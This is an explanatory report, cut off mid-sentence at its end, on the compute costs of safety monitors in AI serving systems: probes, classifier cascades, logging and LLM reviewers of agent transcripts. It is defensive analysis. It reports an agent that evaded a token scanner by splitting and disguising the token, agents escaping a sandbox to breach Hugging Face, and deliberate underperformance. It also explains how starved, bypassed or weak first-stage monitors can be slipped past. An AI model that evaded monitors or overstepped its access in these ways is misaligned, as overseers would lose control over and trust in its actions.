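# Compute budgets for safety monitoring and logging in AI serving systems

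## How a model is served, and where monitors and logs attach

A serving system is the software and hardware that run a trained language model for its users. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run monitors alongside the model, which are automatic checks that score its inputs, internal states, outputs or actions for safety. A monitor can be as small as a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed, or as large as a second language model that reads everything a coding agent did in the past hour. Operators also keep logs so that people or programs can review an exchange later.

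Monitors and logs need processors, memory, data links and disks, which they often share with the model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". The extra compute or time that monitoring adds is usually stated as overhead, a share of what serving takes without it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, compares two of Anthropic's overhead figures, 23.7% for the first classifiers that guarded its Claude models and roughly 1% for a newer system. A compute budget for monitoring sets how much capacity goes to checks like these, and it must also specify what happens to that capacity when requests arrive faster than the machines can handle them.

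### Following one request

A request first reaches a web-facing server. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, based on its code as of August 2025. The server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model processes, and sends the request to one of several running copies of the model. It chooses the copy with the lowest load score, which counts four points for each waiting request and one for each running request. The request then joins a waiting queue. Before every pass through the model, a scheduler makes room for answers already in progress, then admits new requests while memory remains.

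Once the request is admitted, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. This phase is called prefill. In the next phase, decoding, the model generates one token per pass and uses each new token as input to the next pass. Every layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, which the model uses when processing later tokens, and the engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), prefill is typically limited by arithmetic, while decoding is limited by memory, because each pass reads all the model's parameters and the cached keys and values but does relatively little computation.

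The difference between prefill and decoding also applies to monitors that are language models. A classifier that reads a text and returns one score uses nearly all its compute for prefill, while a monitor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict also has to decode, token by token.

After each pass, the engine converts the new token to text and checks whether the answer should end, for example because it has reached a length limit or the model has produced its end marker. In streaming mode, the engine sends the token to the user immediately. If the model is working as an agent, its output may contain a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The tool might be a command line or a payment service. Software outside the model executes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. If the earlier KV cache is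 still available, only the new tokens need prefill. A long agent session is therefore a series of short prefills and decodes, with real actions between them.

### Optimisations that a monitor can disturb

Serving engines are fast because of a few techniques, each of which relies on an assumption about the forward pass that a monitor can break.

The KV cache assumes free GPU memory, and it needs a lot. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) approximates its size for one request as

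KV cache bytes = 2 · L · S · H · D · E

where the 2 stands for key and value, L is the number of layers, S the number of tokens so far, H the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel sets of keys and values), D the length of each vector and E the bytes per number. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of 128 numbers and two bytes per number. It needs 131,072 bytes for every token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens occupies about 1.3 gigabytes. vLLM hands out this memory in blocks of 16 tokens. When the blocks run out, new requests wait, or the engine evicts a running request and recomputes its cache later. A monitor that keeps its own parameters on the same GPU leaves fewer blocks for users.

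A decoding pass has to read all the model's parameters whether it serves one request or fifty, so engines process requests in batches. Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited for its slowest request to finish. According to *GAUSS* (2026), the Orca system introduced continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join after every pass. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the engine flattens the batched requests into one table with a row per token. Code that reads the model's internal states during a pass therefore receives rows from many users' conversations, in an arrangement that changes between passes. Without a current map from rows to requests, it will assign one user's score to another user's conversation. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and process them over several passes ("chunked prefill"), so a monitor that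 scores a whole prompt has to carry its running total across passes.

CUDA graphs save the time the CPU would otherwise spend launching each kernel, or small GPU program. The engine records the sequence of kernels once for each of a fixed set of batch sizes, then replays it with the same data shapes and memory addresses. A hook is code inserted in the model's pass to read or change internal states. It is often ordinary Python that runs on the CPU, which the recording can't include. With such a hook, the engine has to launch every kernel separately, which delays tokens for everyone in the batch, by 154% on average with one research framework that Blum and colleagues tested.

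Attention scores set how much weight each token gives to each earlier one, and a full table of them grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention computes the same attention output as a method that stores the full table, but it calculates the scores in small tiles inside the chip's fast memory and discards them as it goes, so they never reach the GPU's main memory. Some methods for detecting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) read these scores. An operator who wants the scores must compute them a second time or modify the FlashAttention kernel.

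### Measures of speed and of work

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that a system processes per second. Time to first token is the time between a request's arrival and the first token of the answer, and *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) attributes most of it to prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after the first. A larger batch increases both throughput and time per output token, so there is a trade-off between high throughput and short gaps between tokens.

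Monitors affect these measures differently. A check that must approve the prompt before prefill begins adds its full duration to the time to first token. A slow hook increases the time per output token. A classifier that takes GPUs away from the model may lower the system's maximum throughput without changing either latency when traffic is light.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations per token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that each token passes through. A monitor with M parameters that reads every token once therefore increases the arithmetic by a fraction of roughly M/N. For example, a 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15% to the arithmetic of a 27-billion-parameter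 model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper on the newer of the two systems above, uses the same rule to compare kinds of monitor. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's own activations (the intermediate numbers its layers produce), needs about 377,000, even if it reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter classifier therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

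The rule leaves out a term that depends on the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), which follows operation counts that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, gives the fuller version:

operations per token = 2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_attn

Here n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx the context length in tokens and d_attn the width of the attention computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096, the added term equals 2N at about 61,000 tokens. The term is negligible for short chats, but for a monitor that reads the transcript of a long agent session, 2N may underestimate the compute by half or more. The rule also leaves out memory traffic, which limits decoding, so it works better for comparing monitors than for predicting a bill.

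### Where a check can attach

A check can attach at the prompt, the activations, the output stream, the tool call or the stored log. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes the engine as sitting between the web-facing layer and the libraries of GPU kernels. Text is available on the web-facing side of the engine, so only checks on activations require code inside it.

A check on the prompt comes first and can block a request before the main model does any computation, but it has the least information to work with. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question over several functions in a harmless-looking codebase and told the model to piece it together. Such attacks often became detectable only after the model began to answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore run an external classifier, a separate model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, on the prompt and then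 on the answer, in batches of tokens as the model produces them. Their probe reads the main model's activations over the same period. It needs no second model and has to store only one number between tokens, a moving average of its scores.

At the tool call, the agent has proposed an action but not yet carried it out, so a check here can stop a command without discarding the rest of the session. A monitor that reads the log, which comes last, has the most context and can run at any time, but it finds actions only after they have happened. Operators combine monitors at these points. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes probes on activations that pass suspicious activity to a reviewing model (a language model prompted to judge another's reasoning and actions), followed by an investigating agent that can go through whole transcripts.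 This arrangement, in which the monitors that use the least compute run first, is called a cascade.

Checks at the same point in the system can run in-line or asynchronously. In-line monitoring must finish before the system releases an output or takes an action. Asynchronous monitoring runs alongside or afterwards, and the time between the output or action and the verdict is the monitoring lag. For example, the system can use a probe's score to hold back the next token, or it can queue the score for someone to review the next day. Streaming makes the distinction somewhat less clear. If the system shows each batch of tokens while the classifier is still processing it, a flag can stop the rest of the answer but cannot remove the text the user has already seen.

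In-line checks make every user wait a little, while asynchronous checks allow time for harm before they raise an alert. OpenAI's reviewing model reads the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, at the end of each turn, by which time the agent may have run many commands. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports two lags from the same system. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the actions of its agents that had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, though this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and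 no independent check has been published. An alert after half an hour is soon enough for an intrusion that takes more than a day, but too late to stop a single command that deletes a database.

### What checks compete for

Monitoring competes with users most obviously for processor time. If an operator reviews agent transcripts on the same GPUs that serve users, a 100,000-token transcript requires one very long prefill. That prefill can saturate a GPU and delay the next token for users in the middle of an answer. Splitting it into chunks reduces the delay but somewhat lowers throughput.

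Blum and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five sparse autoencoders, which are wide add-on networks that translate activations into more interpretable features. The autoencoders took 11.5 gigabytes of memory on each GPU. The engine handled about 35 requests at a time with them loaded, and about 50 once that memory went back to the KV cache.

Interconnect bandwidth limits how fast activations can be copied off the GPU. The text of a token takes a few bytes, but saving one activation vector per layer takes 262,144 bytes per token in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, at two bytes per number. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the GPU produces such data faster than the link to the host computer can carry it, the data pile up in GPU memory and eventually block the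 model's own computation. This is an example of backpressure, in which a full downstream stage forces the stages before it to slow down or discard data.

Writing to disk can slow serving in the same way. Yu and colleagues processed 640 synthetic requests while recording internal states. The run took 384.1 seconds without a database, 389.1 with a database in memory and 402.7 with the database on disk. The on-disk database added less than 5% to the run time, but the volume of records adds up for an agent. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients to argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical.

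### Starvation, bypass and the average

Starvation means that a monitor gets too little compute, memory or bandwidth to keep up with traffic. Its verdicts come later and later, or it starts to skip work. Yu and colleagues' system has an option to skip recording some requests when it is overloaded so that the model can keep running. In their overload test, skipping these records cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%.

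A request or action bypasses a monitor when it goes through without the monitor checking it. This can happen because the monitor is down and the operator has chosen to let requests through unchecked (fail open) rather than stop them (fail closed), or because no one connected the monitor. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active.

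An average overhead figure doesn't show whether a classifier read every exchange or how long it took when traffic was heavy, partly because of how the figure is calculated. For Anthropic's first classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) averaged the token counts of 1,000 random Claude.ai exchanges and estimated the overhead from those averages. That is a sensible way to estimate the overhead of a classifier that reads everything, but it assumes full coverage and doesn't measure delay.

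The other reason is that a skipped check uses no compute. Suppose monitoring adds 10% when it covers every request. One busy hour carries a fifth of the day's traffic, and during that hour the monitor checks only half of the requests. The day's overhead falls only to 9%, but coverage (the share of requests checked) falls to 50% for an hour that an attacker could choose. If the monitor instead works through its backlog overnight, the overhead is 10%, the same as on a day when every verdict arrived in time. A forgotten route that carries 2% of traffic past the monitor would lower the overhead from 10% to 9.8%. Ordinary variation would easily hide that drop. OpenAI's own average is about 20% extra compute on the inference it monitors, and Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that the overhead depends heavily on the workload.

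## Classifiers and probes that screen every exchange

An operator can check every exchange only if the check run on all of them uses little compute. Anthropic reports cutting its overhead from 23.7% to about 1% by running its compute-intensive classifier on a small share of the traffic and covering the rest with simple arithmetic on activations that the main model already computes.

### A second model that scores the stream

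The 2025 system used two external classifiers, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer while the main model was still generating it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe writing a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, using language models to generate training examples from it, and fine-tuning language models on those examples.

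The answer classifier has a small linear layer on top. At every token, this layer uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the full answer, including the part still to come, is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the stream. The classifier caches its intermediate results, so it can process each new token in one short pass without reprocessing the earlier text.

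A stopped stream does not resume, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training the classifier on this running maximum from the start is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin training with each token's own score and gradually shift to the running maximum.

The version with the 23.7% overhead used two classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With them, the system blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. It also refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations.

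The paper's best-known result comes from a different system, a prototype that Anthropic paid outsiders to attack. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The attackers also exposed a bug in how Anthropic had connected the classifier, which for a time let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

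### A probe that scores the same stream

At token t, a linear probe computes

p(harmful | tokens 1 to t) = σ(wᵀψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is the vector of the main model's activations at that token, w holds one learned weight for each number in the vector, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the brackets is called the logit. ψ_t can come from a single layer or from several layers joined end to end. Cunningham and colleagues used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and their probes did consistently worse with fewer.

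Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests, because the labels describe whole exchanges while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the logit over the latest 16 tokens, and they weighted the error at each position t by

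weight_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged logit, τ is a constant (they used 1) and the sum runs over all scored positions. Positions where the probe predicts no harm get almost no weight, so the probe can safely give the harmless paragraph a low score. A confident false alarm gets a great deal of weight. This suits a streaming check, in which one flag can cut off the rest of an answer. Each change lowered the success rate of stored jailbreak attempts, and the two together lowered it most.

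In service, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with a running average:

m_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · m_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and α sets how quickly earlier scores lose weight in the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used α = 0.5 in an earlier probe whose scores ran from 0 to 1. A single token scored at 0.9 among zeros then lifts the average to 0.45, and three in a row lift it to 0.79. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag the run of three but not the single token.

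For L layers of width d, the probe needs about 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic calculates this for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The result is 376,832 operations, which was rounded to 377,000 earlier. A classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion.

The parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) support the second number, for the classifier, but not the first, for the probe. The 4B model has 3,209 million parameters plus 675 million in its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and twice their sum is 7.8 billion. The 27B model has 1,416 million embedding parameters. Dividing these by Gemma 3's vocabulary of roughly 260,000 tokens gives a width of around 5,400, well above 4,096. Parameter counts alone don't determine the number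 of layers, so the correct total for the probe remains uncertain. The error doesn't change the argument, because even if the probe needed twice as many operations as the paper calculates, the 4B classifier would still need about 10,000 times as many as the probe.

The near-zero overhead assumes that the activations are already available, but extracting them from a busy serving engine adds overhead. The probe is faster, though, because its score for a token is ready while the main model is producing that token, whereas a separate classifier is at least one forward pass behind.

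### Between a probe and a full classifier

An operator can also reuse most of the main model as a classifier and retrain only its final layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the last layer of a Claude 3 Sonnet model, trained the copy to label prompts as harmful or harmless, and fed it the activations from the layers below. They compared it with probes and with separate classifiers of several sizes, all trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts about biological weapons.

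The single retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model. The running-average probe did better than a classifier that uses 2% and worse than one that uses 9%. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

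The researchers assume that the retrained layer uses 4.25% as much compute as the main model and the probe 0.1%, but these figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret. The test prompts included attacks that people had written against other classifiers, but nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly. Such attacks could work better against a probe, because it is part of the model under attack. The comparison covers only prompts, but these make up most of the tokens that Anthropic processes, so savings there matter more.

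### Four systems at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues measured the compute of four designs on a scale where their last-generation system is 100. That baseline resembles the 2025 system but checks answers with a smaller model.

| System | Checks | Relative compute | Refused production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | A Claude Haiku 3.5 classifier on the prompt, a smaller classifier on the answer alone | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
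| Exchange classifier | One Haiku 3.5 classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on everything, a Haiku 4.5 classifier on what it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Production system | A probe on everything, the probe plus a Haiku 4.5 classifier on what it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

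The exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the answer because some answers look harmless on their own. It uses 50% more compute than the baseline because a Haiku-sized model now reads the answers too. The cascade brings compute below the baseline. Its first stage is an internal model about a third the size of the second-stage model, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The first stage also flags about 10% of ordinary traffic, which is tolerable because flagged exchanges go to the second stage instead of being refused immediately.

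In the production system, the probe takes over the first stage. When its score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, their rankings agreed less than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for these combinations on the same exchanges they tested on, so the margin may be somewhat overstated, though equal weights did nearly as well.

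The company ran the production system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe escalated.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But in the table, the production system refuses somewhat more than the two designs before it. The 0.38% also came from a sample of conversations under an earlier set of rules, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

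#### Red-teaming results

Anthropic again paid outsiders to red-team each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unguarded model. The red-teamers found 0.0187 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the last-generation system, 0.0089 in the exchange classifier, 0.0088 in the cascade and 0.0051 in the production system.

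Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When the paper was released in January 2026, the production system had withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak.

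These counts are small. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, attackers would find an average of 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none almost half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also raised the rewards and replaced half the questions along the way, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The results fit the claim that protection held up while compute use fell to about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's, but they are not enough to show that the production system is harder to break.

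### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of a two-stage cascade per exchange is

C = c1 + p · c2

where c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 the cost of the second and p the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula and take p from harmless prompts only, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

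For Anthropic's two-stage cascade, set the cost of the second stage to 1. The first stage then costs 1/3, and p is 0.1:

C = 1/3 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share reported in the January 2026 paper. The cascade therefore uses 2.3 times less compute than running its second stage on everything. According to the paper, switching to the newer second-stage classifier by itself reduces compute threefold. Together, the two changes should reduce compute 6.9 times relative to the exchange classifier, but the measured reduction was 5.4 times.

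A higher escalation rate can't explain the gap alone, because it would push the first stage's share well below 77%. Rounding might explain some of it, because "one third", "10%" and "3x" are all approximate. The formula is more accurate for comparing the two cascades. A probe adds almost no compute, so the production system comes to about 0 + 0.055 · 1 = 0.055. The other cascade's 0.433 is 7.9 times as high, close to the paper's figure of roughly 8. Since both cascades use a Haiku 4.5 classifier in the second stage, the error may come from the comparison between old and new classifiers. The formula also assumes that every exchange takes an average amount of compute. If the first stage tends to escalate long conversations, actual compute use will be higher than an estimate based on p.

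With a first-stage compute of 1/3, the formula gives a total of at least 0.333 even if nothing is escalated, so Anthropic could have saved at most 23% by tuning the threshold. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is close to p · c2, and the threshold controls it by setting p. On its stored attack exchanges, Anthropic found settings at which the cascade starting with the probe outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. In production, where 5.5% of exchanges are escalated, the saving is about 18-fold.

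The drawback is that compute use becomes less predictable. In the two-stage cascade, doubling the escalation rate from 10% to 20% would raise total compute by 23%. In the production system, doubling the rate from 5.5% to 11% would double the total, which matters most when traffic is already heavy.

The claim of about 1% is plausible on these numbers. If the baseline of 100 corresponds to roughly the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead, then 3.5 corresponds to 0.8%. But Anthropic states the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overhead percentage depends on how much compute the guarded model uses.

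A first stage can screen for topics rather than attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 start with a fast classifier that detects only whether a text is about biology. If it is, the system runs a second check that uses more compute. Even a harmless question about yeast triggers that check, so the escalation rate depends on how often users ask about biology. Anthropic's probe targets jailbreak attempts, so ordinary biology questions should escalate less often, although the researchers found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

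### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has put probes into production to detect a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with probes that read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the prompt. These experiments informed the probes that now run in Gemini products.

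Long prompts were the hard part. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and their activations take up so much memory that training probes on these prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested whether they also worked on long ones. For the test, the team hid harmful requests before, between or after large code repositories, and built harmless prompts of similar length from ordinary coding requests.

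| Detector | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe over 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as classifier | 55.4% | 0.2% |

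An average over all tokens fails because a few harmful sentences barely change the result among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the harmless ones still outweigh the rest because there are so many of them. A maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance for a false peak, and a running average over a million tokens has many such chances.

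Anthropic's probe also relies on a running average, and Anthropic cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens in its published comparison of the probe with external classifiers. The probe reads all layers and was trained differently, so the 13.6% doesn't directly apply to it. An operator that allows much longer prompts would still need to measure false alarms at those lengths.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that runs each token's activations through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting the score of a short harmful passage. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single high-scoring token, unless that token holds most of its window's attention weight. An automated search of about 2,500 probe designs, run by a language model,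 found one that performed about as well.

Attention usually means storing and revisiting all earlier tokens. These probes avoid that, because the weight of a token does not depend on later ones except through a shared total. After token n + 1, the plain attention probe updates its output A with

A_(n+1) = A_n + β_(n+1) · (v_(n+1) − A_n)

where v is the new token's value and β its share of all the attention weight so far. This is a running average with a variable speed. Each part of the probe has to store only two numbers, however long the prompt is. The windowed version also keeps the last ten scores.

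#### Comparing the probe with Gemini

How the chosen probe compares with Gemini depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. The team combined all error rates into one score, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. On that score, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the probe 2.64%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. An appendix lowers the weight of a missed attack to 1, which raises the probe's threshold and puts it ahead of Flash, with an error of 0.88% against 1.32%. But the probe then misses 17% of plain short attacks, about twice as many as Flash.

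The cascade uses two thresholds. It lets through prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Anthropic's version has no upper threshold, so its probe cannot refuse anything without the classifier's evaluation. Google's arrangement saves compute on obvious attacks, but a confident mistake by the probe gets no review.

The probe and Flash together had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as both 8% and about 3%. By the cascade formula, 8% would mean about a twelfth of the cost and 3% about a thirty-third. A fiftieth is possible only if the prompts sent to Flash are shorter than average, or if the figures describe different settings. Flash also beat the more expensive Pro as the second stage at every budget, even though the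 team did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

### What a cheap first stage misses

Probes are weakest where the operator can tolerate few false alarms. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a medical consultation. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on synthetic examples, then tested on six outside datasets. They ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the compute, again not counting the compute needed to produce the activations.

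At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be adequate as the only check if each alarm interrupted a user. The probe did substantially better at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, which are workable for a first stage if the second stage uses little enough compute. By the cascade formula, a 20% escalation rate would require a fifth of the compute needed to run the full second stage on all traffic, nearly four times Anthropic's share.

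The probe mistakenly rated a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency". Humour and mild wording, such as "minor wound", sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. On Google's tests, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

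A second stage corrects some of this. It has enough compute to consider the whole exchange, so it can clear the delivery question that a single word had pushed over the threshold. It can also settle cases with middling probe scores. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, the cascade matched that model's accuracy while running it on only 40% of the cases. Even a model that did worse alone than the probe improved the result, because it made different errors. Putting a probe in front of the strongest language model in the study reduced compute but did not improve accuracy.

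Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, far more than in ordinary traffic, so the 40% figure does not predict the escalation rate in service. Labelled examples from the operator's own traffic help more directly. As few as 32 markedly improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model on the datasets where the team tried this.

An exchange that the probe scores as safe never reaches the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore has to fool only the weaker detector, and that good accuracy on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of how hard that is. An operator can lower the first threshold, as Anthropic did in its two-stage cascade when it tuned the first stage to flag nearly all known attacks. That catches more of the exchanges that resemble past attacks, but each additional percentage point of traffic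 escalated adds 1% of the compute the second stage would need to screen all traffic.

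## Language models that review an agent's reasoning and actions

The monitors described so far score one exchange at a time, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation's backend. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the token never appeared in one piece.

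A monitor that sees only the second attempt has to work out why a program assembles a string from two odd fragments, but the purpose is fairly obvious if the monitor also sees the blocked attempt. In this case the agent also wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. A reviewing model can use all of this evidence, and because its instructions are in plain language, it can look for connections between steps that nobody anticipated when training a classifier.

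After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the agent's full sequence of steps. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

### What the reviewer reads and returns

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that are given different parts of an agent's trajectory. An action-only monitor reads the inputs, the tool calls, their results and the final output. A chain-of-thought-only monitor reads the inputs and the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI runs on Astra's traffic, reads everything.

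An agent's actions alone often reveal severe damage, such as a deleted database. They reveal much less when an agent deliberately does poor work, because the result looks like an honest failure. The agent's reasoning may show that the failure was deliberate, but an outside reviewer may not have access to it. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra, the interface left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated cyberattacks.

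Operators can call the reviewer at different times. Codex's Auto-review feature has a second model check certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour instead runs asynchronously. An operator could also call a reviewer every few steps, or only when a monitor that uses less compute escalates a case.

The reviewer usually returns a label, a severity level and an explanation. In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Astra produce a new final turn for each. The monitor then rated every turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

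The monitor put 13.62% of the tasks at level 1 or 2, 34 tasks at level 3 and none at level 4. People would have to read about 7,400 transcripts if they reviewed every case from level 1 upwards, but only 34 if they started at level 3. The choice of starting level affects staffing far more than compute, because the model has to process every transcript either way.

OpenAI's experience monitoring its own employees' coding agents also suggests that human review can be manageable. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations, or around seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from deliberate red-teaming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring but a fairly weak test, because employees can report only what they notice.

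### The cost of rereading a transcript

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Its own engine caches earlier context, so the agent processes 200,000 tokens in total. A reviewer without a cache has to process the whole transcript again each time the operator calls it. With n steps of s tokens and a review every r steps, it reads

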